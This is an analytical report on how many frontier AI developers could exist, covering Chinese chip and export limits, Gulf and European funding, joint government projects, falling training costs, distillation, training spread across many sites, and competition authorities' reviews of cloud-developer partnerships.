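Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 23 million chips in the same year. Huawei produces about a quarter as many, and each is rated to do about a seventh as much arithmetic. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic memory supply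 in 2028 would raise it to only about 11 percent.

Scarce chips also reduce how much computing a given budget can buy. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which it assumes costs $20,000. The B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips are equal on memory speed per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic for some kinds of work, but Nvidia's better software probably widens its advantage in practice.

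The American and Chinese governments have both been restricting Chinese developers' other ways of getting computing power. The United States began cutting China off from the best AI chips in 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules, allowing officials to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but China then limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped sending more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

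Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November the US government issued a rule against this, effective immediately. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Sellers also need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain them, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

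| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | Shortage of memory |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Beijing's import restrictions |
| Foreign cloud capacity rented in 2026 | about 1 million | The American rule of November 2026 |

The cloud estimate comes from *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a summary of a Hong Kong newspaper report by the Russian technology site ServerNews. Its forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 predates the new rule. If the rule works, Chinese developers could lose access to more computing power than Huawei makes in a year, but it may not work fully. Stewart describes trade records from April 2024 to June 2025 in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent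 with known smuggling cases, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

For now, chips limit China more than money does, but money would soon become the problem if chips were freely available. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. At about $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $90 billion. Rhodium Group also thinks that both finance and chips limit Chinese investment.

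### How many Chinese developers could reach the frontier?

No Chinese developer is likely to match the world's largest training run in 2030 using Huawei's chips. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the hardware for that run costs $200 billion, slightly more than all the AI investment Rhodium expects from the Chinese companies in 2027. Chinese hardware also provides less computing power for the money. One developer might match the run if the United States resumed sales of its best chips to China and Beijing allowed them in.

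One or two Chinese developers could probably get within a factor of ten of the largest run. That would take a cluster costing $20 billion at American prices. If chips make up about half the hardware cost, as they have in past runs, such a cluster would hold about 600,000 H100-equivalents today, or two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. Huawei will make more by 2030, but $20 billion will also buy more computing power by then. If developers could also use foreign chips or rent capacity, three or four might get that close. ByteDance and Alibaba have the most income, while Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have the stronger record of raising money solely for model development.

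The Chinese position looks better on capability. Fortune reports that large American companies are adopting Chinese models to control costs, and calls the narrowing of the gap remarkable given the export controls. In October, Moonshot was 12 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, with a small fraction of the leader's revenue. Several Chinese developers could still be within a year of the best models in 2030 if cheaper training methods keep making up for their lack of chips.

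### Gulf money mostly buys shares

The sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar manage more than $2 trillion, so they could pay to build a frontier developer from scratch. They have mostly invested in American developers instead. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and helped start Stargate, the data centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank. Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, which the Saudi sovereign fund set up in 2025, put $3 billion into xAI early in 2026.

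Gulf states also provide land, power and buildings. The technology group G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. One gigawatt of capacity typically costs about $44 billion, according to Epoch AI. The project gives the Emirates some influence over an important supplier and a share of its growth, but OpenAI is still the developer using the chips.

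Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute also trains models locally. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a fifth as much as GPT-4. That was impressive for a country of about ten million people, but the gap in training compute has since widened, and Gulf funds have spent much more on foreign developers than on successors to Falcon.

The Gulf states also need American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to each of G42 and Humain. That is about 88,000 H100-equivalents each, only slightly more than Horinger has. A Gulf government that wanted its own frontier developer would need far more, and the United States would have to agree to supply a competitor to its own companies. Buying shares in those companies is easier and probably more profitable, but it gives existing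 developers more money without adding new ones.

### Europe, India and South Korea

The European Union's main programme is to build AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The EU opened bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026. With contributions from member states, it hopes to provide over €10 billion of public money and attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened, and that the chips will be American.

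The table sets the programme beside two smaller ones.

| Programme | Planned budget | What it pays for | Compared with a $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion, public and private (about $35 billion) | Up to seven computing centres | A third of the cluster that one run would need |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | Shared chips, training and several domestic model builders | 12 percent of the run cost |
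| South Korea's national model project | About $0.4 billion | Chips, data and staff for competing teams | 4 percent of the run cost |

The European money would be split among seven sites, giving each about $5 billion. At Epoch AI's typical costs, that buys roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth as many as Colossus 2 has. Putting all the money into one site would give Europe a cluster large enough for a training run costing around $3 billion. But member states that contribute want a centre of their own, and the programme is also meant to serve universities and small companies.

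A finished gigafactory would still need a developer to hire researchers, pay for years of experiments and find customers. Staff pay can be close to half the cost of developing a model, and governments rarely pay what the leading companies do. Mistral is the obvious European candidate for this role. Cheap public computing could save it billions and bring it closer to the frontier, but it would still have to raise the rest of the money.

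### Building last year's model

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that only a handful of states can train AI at the leaders' pace. The cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Other countries can still run models on their own hardware, control how public services use them, and keep sensitive data at home.

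The growth in training costs is a particular problem for governments because they set budgets years ahead. If a state set aside enough for today's largest run and took three years to build the data centre, the money would cover between 2 and 13 percent of the largest run at that point. If it finished within a year, the money would cover between 29 and 50 percent. A determined government could therefore build something like the previous year's best model, but would struggle to match the current one.

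A year-old model may be good enough for many purposes. A government worried about losing access to foreign AI could use one to run its offices or check its software for weaknesses. It would be less useful against an opponent with the latest model. Woodward and Rogoyski, who write about cyber defence, are most concerned about that case. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep downloadable models in reserve, and pool resources with their neighbours. Of these measures, only pooling resources could produce another frontier developer.

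### Joint projects between governments

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies pool their resources in a partnership to carry out frontier training runs. The partnership would start with a pilot project, and governments would increase their investment if the pilot went well. Later it would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with rival states. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give countries a strong reason to join.

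The case for sharing the cost of frontier training is that it is growing fast. GPT-4's training run used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2's. Another increase of that size is possible by 2030, and Belfield expects it to require a five-gigawatt data centre and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's usual construction cost puts a data centre of that size at about $220 billion, which is consistent with Belfield's estimate. Spread over five years, that is $44 billion a year, or 3 percent of NATO members' military spending in 2024.

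So the alliance could afford it. Belfield argues that a joint project would also be more secure than a corporate one, and more legitimate because several governments would be accountable for it. He accepts that the case for it becomes much weaker if larger training runs stop producing better models, or if better methods make such runs unnecessary.

A "CERN for AI" would be a publicly funded laboratory owned by many countries, like the particle physics centre near Geneva. Some advocates want it to train frontier models, while others want it to do academic and safety research that companies neglect. Training frontier models would cost far more. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that an ambitious European version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. CERN itself spends about $1.5 billion a year. When the European Commission announced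 its gigafactory fund in 2025, it called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI", but seven separate sites open to outside users have little in common with a single laboratory pursuing one programme.

The most serious objection to both ideas is probably that they would be too slow. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect to start research in 2034. Physicists can wait because what they study does not change, but AI chips lose value quickly, and a model that arrives two years late is no longer at the frontier. A joint project could avoid some of the delay by renting existing data centres, but it would then depend on the companies it was supposed to replace.

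Sharing control would also be difficult. Members would have to agree on who may use the model, whether to sell it, and what to do if it proves dangerous. If the United States led the partnership, it would supply most of the chips and could cut off its partners, as it cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. In a purely European project, no member could cut off the others, but the chips would still come from the United States. The leading developers would also have little reason to hand over their methods while investors were offering them money on good terms.

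### When state backing leaves fewer developers

A government that pays for one developer may reduce the total number of developers. Belfield's partnership would do this deliberately by absorbing the remaining projects, which would leave the United States and its allies with one frontier developer where there are now at least three. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to drop the weakest in stages until two remained. The programme had so little money that funding all five for long would have left each of them too small.

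China may face the same choice on a larger scale. If six developers shared Huawei's 2026 output equally, each would get about 147,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice what Horinger has. A single developer with the whole supply would have more than three quarters of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Concentrating the chips this way would improve Beijing's chance of having one company at the frontier, but the other five developers, including some that investors are happy to fund, would get none of Huawei's output.

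State money can also push out foreign competitors, just as a rich parent company's money can. If a state-funded developer entered a market that already had three developers and no room for a fourth, all four would lose money on AI, but the newcomer would have a government to cover its losses.

Governments also funded a new maker of airliners. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Britain and Spain joined later. The governments lent it money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid the loans only as the planes sold. When Airbus was founded, the United States had three makers of large airliners, but Lockheed left the business in the 1980s and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Airbus contributed by taking orders that both companies needed, though it wasn't the only cause. Airbus needed nearly 30 years to catch up with Boeing, in an industry where a design can sell for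 decades.

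## Could cheaper training let more developers reach the frontier?

Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper very quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. If a $10 billion training run got cheaper at anything like that rate, a company with $1 billion could soon afford one, but the leaders would have used the same savings to build better models.

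### Why training gets cheaper

The largest saving probably comes from software, which includes both algorithms and training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, some for training models and some for running them, and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

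These estimates differ so much because developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. The tenfold figure also seems too high to come from algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would mean a millionfold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models.

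Hardware improves more slowly. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, so the cost of each operation fell by about a third a year. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the chips' theoretical top speed and leaves out the rest of the data centre.

Followers can also learn from the leaders by reading papers, hiring people who worked on earlier models, studying finished products and avoiding approaches that failed. Nobody has measured how much this saves on its own, but it is included in estimates of how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Using a few direct comparisons, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median fall of about tenfold a year, though its researchers consider this method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up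 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold.

Such catch-up rates are high partly because they follow the cheapest model at each level of ability, and that model may depend heavily on a more expensive predecessor. They are a reasonable guide to how quickly last year's capability gets cheaper, but they don't show that a developer can build next year's best model at a similar discount. The price of using AI, as opposed to training it, falls five- to tenfold a year for a given test score, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), but part of that fall can come from suppliers accepting lower profits.

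### Leaders get the savings too

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so developers already ahead can advance further.

Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on a training run and a follower spends $1 billion. Software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.5-fold, so each dollar achieves 4.5 times as much after a year. The table shows each developer's effective compute, which counts software gains as extra computing power. The follower's run today counts as 1.

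| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower spending $1 billion | 1 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Leader spending $10 billion | 10 | 45 | 203 |
| Leader whose budget triples every year | 10 | 135 | 1,823 |

After 18 months, the follower can match the leader's present model for a tenth of what the leader paid. But if the follower's budget stays at that tenth, a leader with a constant budget still has ten times as much effective compute, and a leader that triples its budget every year has 90 times as much after two years. In the second case, the follower would need about five years to reach the level that the leader reaches in two.

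If the follower also triples its budget every year, it reaches each level less than 11 months after the leader, instead of 18, although the leader still spends ten times as much. A short lag can therefore result from rapid progress by everyone, even if the follower can't afford what the leader is buying.

DeepSeek's 2025 models illustrate the performance effect. Its December model used about as much training compute as its May model but scored 4 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's best score rose by about 7 points between April and December, so DeepSeek improved without catching up. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the gap may not have widened.

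The example also assumes that both developers get every improvement at the same time. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to get more of the improvements and to get them earlier. Leaders employ many of the best researchers and have become secretive about their findings. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders that design their own chips may also pay less for computing. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers get from a GB300. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, which Google avoids paying by designing the chip itself.

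Some algorithmic improvements also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the performance of the older LSTM with 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and with 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. The researchers estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed at recent frontier scales by a factor of more than 3,000. In very small runs, the factor may have been only 20, which is less than chips improved over a similar period.

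The large figure relies on a long extrapolation, because the biggest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less than any commercial model uses. If the pattern holds, it hurts universities and small start-ups much more than DeepSeek, which trains with several million times as much compute as the largest experiment. But the pattern could also make discoveries more expensive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a developer has to test a method at many scales to learn how much it saves if the savings depend on scale, and large tests are easier for companies with spare chips.

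### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

Some people think cheap training has already ended the leaders' advantage. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that DeepSeek refuted the idea of ever more expensive models when it matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 for a reported $6 million. Amodei had predicted in April 2024 that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, so Grogan concludes that DeepSeek reached the frontier for a thousandth of the expected price.

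The $6 million is the cost of one training run for V3, the model DeepSeek built on to make R1, which matched o1. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

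Other measures of cost give much larger sums. The V3 training run used 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each, before servers, networking and buildings. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owns it had spent well over $1 billion on servers. That total covers the fund's other work too, so it overstates what DeepSeek spent on V3. Even so, a newcomer with only $6 million could not have developed V3.

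Grogan also compares DeepSeek's cost with a forecast for models that didn't exist yet. A fairer comparison is with an American model of similar ability. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek's run was roughly four to nine times cheaper by those figures, which is impressive but not far from what ordinary software progress would deliver over that time. Amodei runs a competitor and had reason to play down the achievement, though his account fits the published efficiency rates reasonably well.

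Du compares V3 with GPT-4.5, which cost an estimated $340 million, and finds that DeepSeek paid about as much per operation but used 115 times fewer operations. Du attributes the difference to V3's mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which would explain only about an 18-fold reduction in operations. GPT-4.5 was also a much larger project, and OpenAI hasn't published its design, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek could have built GPT-4.5 for $5 million.

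### How much followers save

If most research compute goes to finding out what works, a developer that already knows can skip much of the search. Companies further from the frontier should then use a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, whose share was close to OpenAI's. Excluding video models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about Z.ai's level.

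On those shares, even MiniMax would spend about $44 billion on research compute for every $10 billion of final runs, compared with about $100 billion at OpenAI. MiniMax would save a little over half, much less than the 90 percent a follower would save if it could skip the search completely. Three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The saving is much clearer in total spending. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over roughly comparable 12-month periods. Z.ai's figure covers only computing it bought from others, not equipment it owned. Still, a company could build models good enough to sell, and later go public, with about a twentieth of OpenAI's research compute budget.

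Later Chinese models support the same conclusion. In January 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took 11 times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵. If those estimates were exact, the compute needed for a given ability would have been falling about 170-fold a year. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the real saving was probably smaller. Still, Moonshot must have learned a good deal from models that others had paid to develop.

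One way to make training cheaper is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's answers serve as worked examples, so developers need less computing and human effort to teach their model what a good answer looks like. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to Denain and Wu.

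Distillation is much better for catching up than for getting ahead. It saves the most money when the stronger model can already do what the follower wants, and it can't supply answers that no existing model can give. The follower also has to wait for the leader to release a model. A developer that wanted to overtake the leaders would eventually have to pay for its own exploration, and its budget would approach theirs. The four Chinese developers that raised $27 billion in 2026 needed so much because keeping up now costs far more than $6 million.

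### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the lag behind the frontier range from four months to about eight. Epoch AI compares the best models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones, and Chinese models with American ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills.

| Models compared with the leaders | Lag |
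|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese models, general ability, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Open-weight models, finding and exploiting software flaws, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, judging furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months |

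The four-month figure is probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't practise on, as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from testers running Chinese models through outside companies that set them up badly. Still, doubling the four-month figure would bring it into line with CAISI's estimate.

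Followers sometimes get closer than that. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and apps when it came out in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On a broader ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less. By late October, however, Moonshot was 12 points behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index.

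Cheap training has kept several developers within a year of the frontier, close enough to give customers a real choice, but it hasn't yet put any of them in the lead. Every model that has set a new high on Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American, even though Chinese developers had the published research, the distilled data and several years to use them.

### If memory stays scarce

All these savings could slow if chips stop getting cheaper. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines the effects of a long memory shortage. Memory makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's parts, and contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. New factories should add substantial capacity in 2027 and 2028, but one of the three main suppliers has warned that the shortage could last until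 2030.

In both of Matsuoka's cases, the compute in a frontier run grows 2.5-fold a year. The cost per FLOP falls by 25 percent a year if memory prices recover in 2028, and by only 10 percent if they don't. The cost of a run therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.875 a year in the first case and 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 in the second.

| | 2026 | 2030, memory recovers | 2030, shortage continues |
|---|---|---|---|
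| Frontier training run | $1.5 billion | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| Adding near-frontier skills to a free model | $40 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Matsuoka compares the result to the car market. A few developers would sell luxury models to customers who need the best, such as scientists and firms that want an AI agent to work reliably for long periods. Everyone else would use cheap models that many companies could make. Some evidence for this split comes from OpenRouter, where Anthropic earned about 42 percent of the revenue in May 2026 while handling only 11 percent of the text.

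If an $18 billion run made up the share of research compute that Denain and Wu found, its developer would spend $80 billion to $180 billion a year on research compute. Under the √(*S*/*F*) formula, a $1 trillion market would support two or three such developers. With a $38 billion run, it would support only one or two. The count would be lower if luxury customers spent much less than $1 trillion.

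The growth rate of compute affects these results far more than the memory shortage does. The shortage roughly doubles the cost of a run in 2030. If compute instead kept growing fivefold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the run would cost about $300 billion even if memory prices recovered. Matsuoka implicitly assumes that developers will slow down, but doesn't model why. The assumption may be right, since few companies could pay $300 billion for one run, and $18 billion is roughly what a run would cost on the $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's middle scenario.

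His assumptions about hardware are somewhat pessimistic compared with the historical record, in which the cost per operation fell by a third a year. That record ends in 2025, before the worst of the price rises, so a slower decline seems reasonable for the next year or two. But the decline would stay at 10 percent a year for four years only if the new memory factories made little difference.

The $5 million for a cheap model covers distillation and further training of a base model that someone else built and gave away, but not the base model's original training. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights in order to earn more from them, the cost would jump. Even if they continue, a company that spends $5 million gets a model roughly at the previous frontier, so Matsuoka's cheap tier could have hundreds of members without increasing the number of frontier developers.

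Matsuoka also calculates that companies with older chips have a lasting cost advantage over newcomers. In 2026, a newcomer pays 3.2 times as much as the owner of fully depreciated chips to move the same amount of data through memory. This ratio applies mainly to serving customers, and it compares the newcomer's full cost with the owner's running cost alone. An owner that could rent out its chips gives up that income by using them, so its real advantage is smaller.

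### Training across many sites

Several organisations could connect the chips they already have instead of building one huge data centre. The main obstacle is the time it takes to send data between them. In ordinary training, every chip works on different examples and then shares its proposed changes to the model with all the others before the next step. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means sending about 144 gigabytes per step. A fast link inside a data centre can send this in around three seconds, while a one-gigabit internet connection takes 19 minutes.

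Newer methods let each site take many training steps before sharing results with the others. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, used eight groups of chips and matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though only on small models. Developers can also compress the data they send. These savings are limited because the sites' copies of the model diverge more the longer they train separately, and each additional site helps less. Each site must also usually hold a full copy of the model, which takes many expensive chips for the largest models.

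A group of contributors trained Covenant-72B over the internet and released it in March 2026. It was the largest model trained this way at the time, with 72 billion parameters, and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 1,000 times as much.

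The gap has been narrowing. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, they would catch up in about five years, shortly after 2030. But most of that growth came when the runs were tiny and a few more volunteers could multiply their size. Closing the rest of the gap would take contributors with tens of thousands of modern chips, and most owners of that many chips can rent them out at a good price.

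Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of operations someone has to pay for. It is more useful to organisations that have enough money in total but have split it between sites. Europe's seven planned gigafactories could in principle train one model together, which would recover much of the scale lost by dividing the budget. Leading developers benefit too, because they have trouble finding enough power at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.

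### When efficiency would add developers

In Sutton's account, developers spend what they save on better models, so a saving that applies equally to every developer leaves their number unchanged. If they instead kept the quality of their models fixed, the √(*S*/*F*) formula implies that cutting costs to a quarter would double the number of developers the market could support.

Efficiency gains would do more to help smaller developers catch up if larger training runs stopped producing better results. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and give the example of programs that read handwritten digits. These passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which bigger budgets brought almost no improvement and smaller developers could catch up. General-purpose AI has no obvious ceiling, but individual uses do. Once a model can summarise documents or answer routine customer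 questions as well as anyone needs, buyers have little reason to pay for a better one. If that happened across most paid work, many developers could make the best model that customers wanted, though leaders might still keep those customers if their products were hard to leave.

A new method that needed little compute could also bring more developers to the frontier, but only if they could learn it quickly and the leaders gained little by applying it on a larger scale. Scale-dependent methods such as the transformer have the opposite effect, because they increase the reward for spending more. Grogan treats GPT-5 as proof that frontier ability no longer requires enormous pre-training runs, but the research behind GPT-5 probably took more compute than before, even though its final run was smaller.

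AI that does AI research could widen the gap further. Tadepalli models whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, as AI systems improved their successors. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations, but he says the data are too poor to treat that figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. In the model, chips determine how many AI researchers a company can run, so a developer with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers. Followers could still copy the results once they became known, but each month of delay would leave them further behind.

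## Could laws and competition policy change the number?

Governments can also change the number of frontier developers without funding them. They can make entry cheaper, for instance by granting building permits faster. Competition authorities can stop a large company from buying a developer or tying it to a single supplier. Safety laws may reduce the number if they add costs that small developers struggle to pay. A legal limit on the growth of training would make it cheaper to stay at the frontier, and could change the number more than the other policies.

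### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The developers received discounted computing, but had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Some agreements also gave the investor exclusive rights.

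FTC staff were concerned that cloud companies might withhold computing power from other developers, that partners would find it hard to switch providers, and that investors could use what they learned to build competing models. The staff did not determine whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) dismissed the discussion of these risks as speculation, because the study was quick and covered only three partnerships. But Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman three days later, agreed that the FTC had to keep large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to weaken competition.

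| Authority | Partnership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | All three | Staff report in January 2025, with no ruling |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Amazon and Anthropic | Did not qualify for a merger investigation, September 2024 |
| CMA | Google and Anthropic | Did not qualify, November 2024 |
| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | Did not qualify, March 2025 |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | No merger review, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control, June 2024 |

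Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that British law recognises three levels of control over a company, and that a merger exists only when an investor moves up a level. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held the lowest level, "material influence", over OpenAI since 2019 and had not moved beyond it, so its much larger investment in 2023 didn't count as a merger. According to Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, the CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

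The European Commission also said in 2024 that control of computing, cloud services and distribution could let companies shut out rivals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). In November 2025 the Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms. That inquiry concerns cloud customers in general, not just AI developers.

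The FTC opened a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a new FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns their treatment of consumers rather than competition.

Scrutiny may still have had some effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and OpenAI gained more freedom to use other cloud companies in January 2025. But OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying, so it would probably have pushed for that freedom anyway.

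### What blocking a partnership would do

A cloud company that owns a large stake in a developer could eventually buy the rest. The FTC found that the three partnerships left this possibility open. Blocking a takeover keeps a developer in the market as long as it has another source of money. In 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, which showed that it could also review less obvious takeovers. It allowed the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

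Blocking a supplier's original investment in a developer is much riskier. Amazon and Google had put $10.55 billion into Anthropic by January 2025, slightly more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025. Without them, Anthropic would have had to find other investors before it had much revenue, as a newcomer still would. A ban on further investment by its suppliers would do Anthropic far less damage now, because it has had many other investors to turn to since its public listing.

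Authorities could instead allow the investment and forbid the terms that tie a developer to its backer, but those terms help make the investment attractive. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which must spend $4 billion of it on the company's cloud services. If those services cost $2.4 billion to provide, the cloud company earns $1.6 billion on them. If the developer then fails, the cloud company has lost $3.4 billion instead of $5 billion. Without the spending requirement, it might invest less or demand a larger stake.

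A ban on exclusivity looks safer because it lets the developer add suppliers without taking away the first one's revenue. Such a ban would do more to keep existing developers independent than to create new ones.

### Measures that mainly help customers

Gahntz recommends four government measures that would help in most or all of his scenarios: requiring interoperability, making it easier to switch cloud providers, using public purchasing strategically, and attaching structural conditions to public spending on AI.

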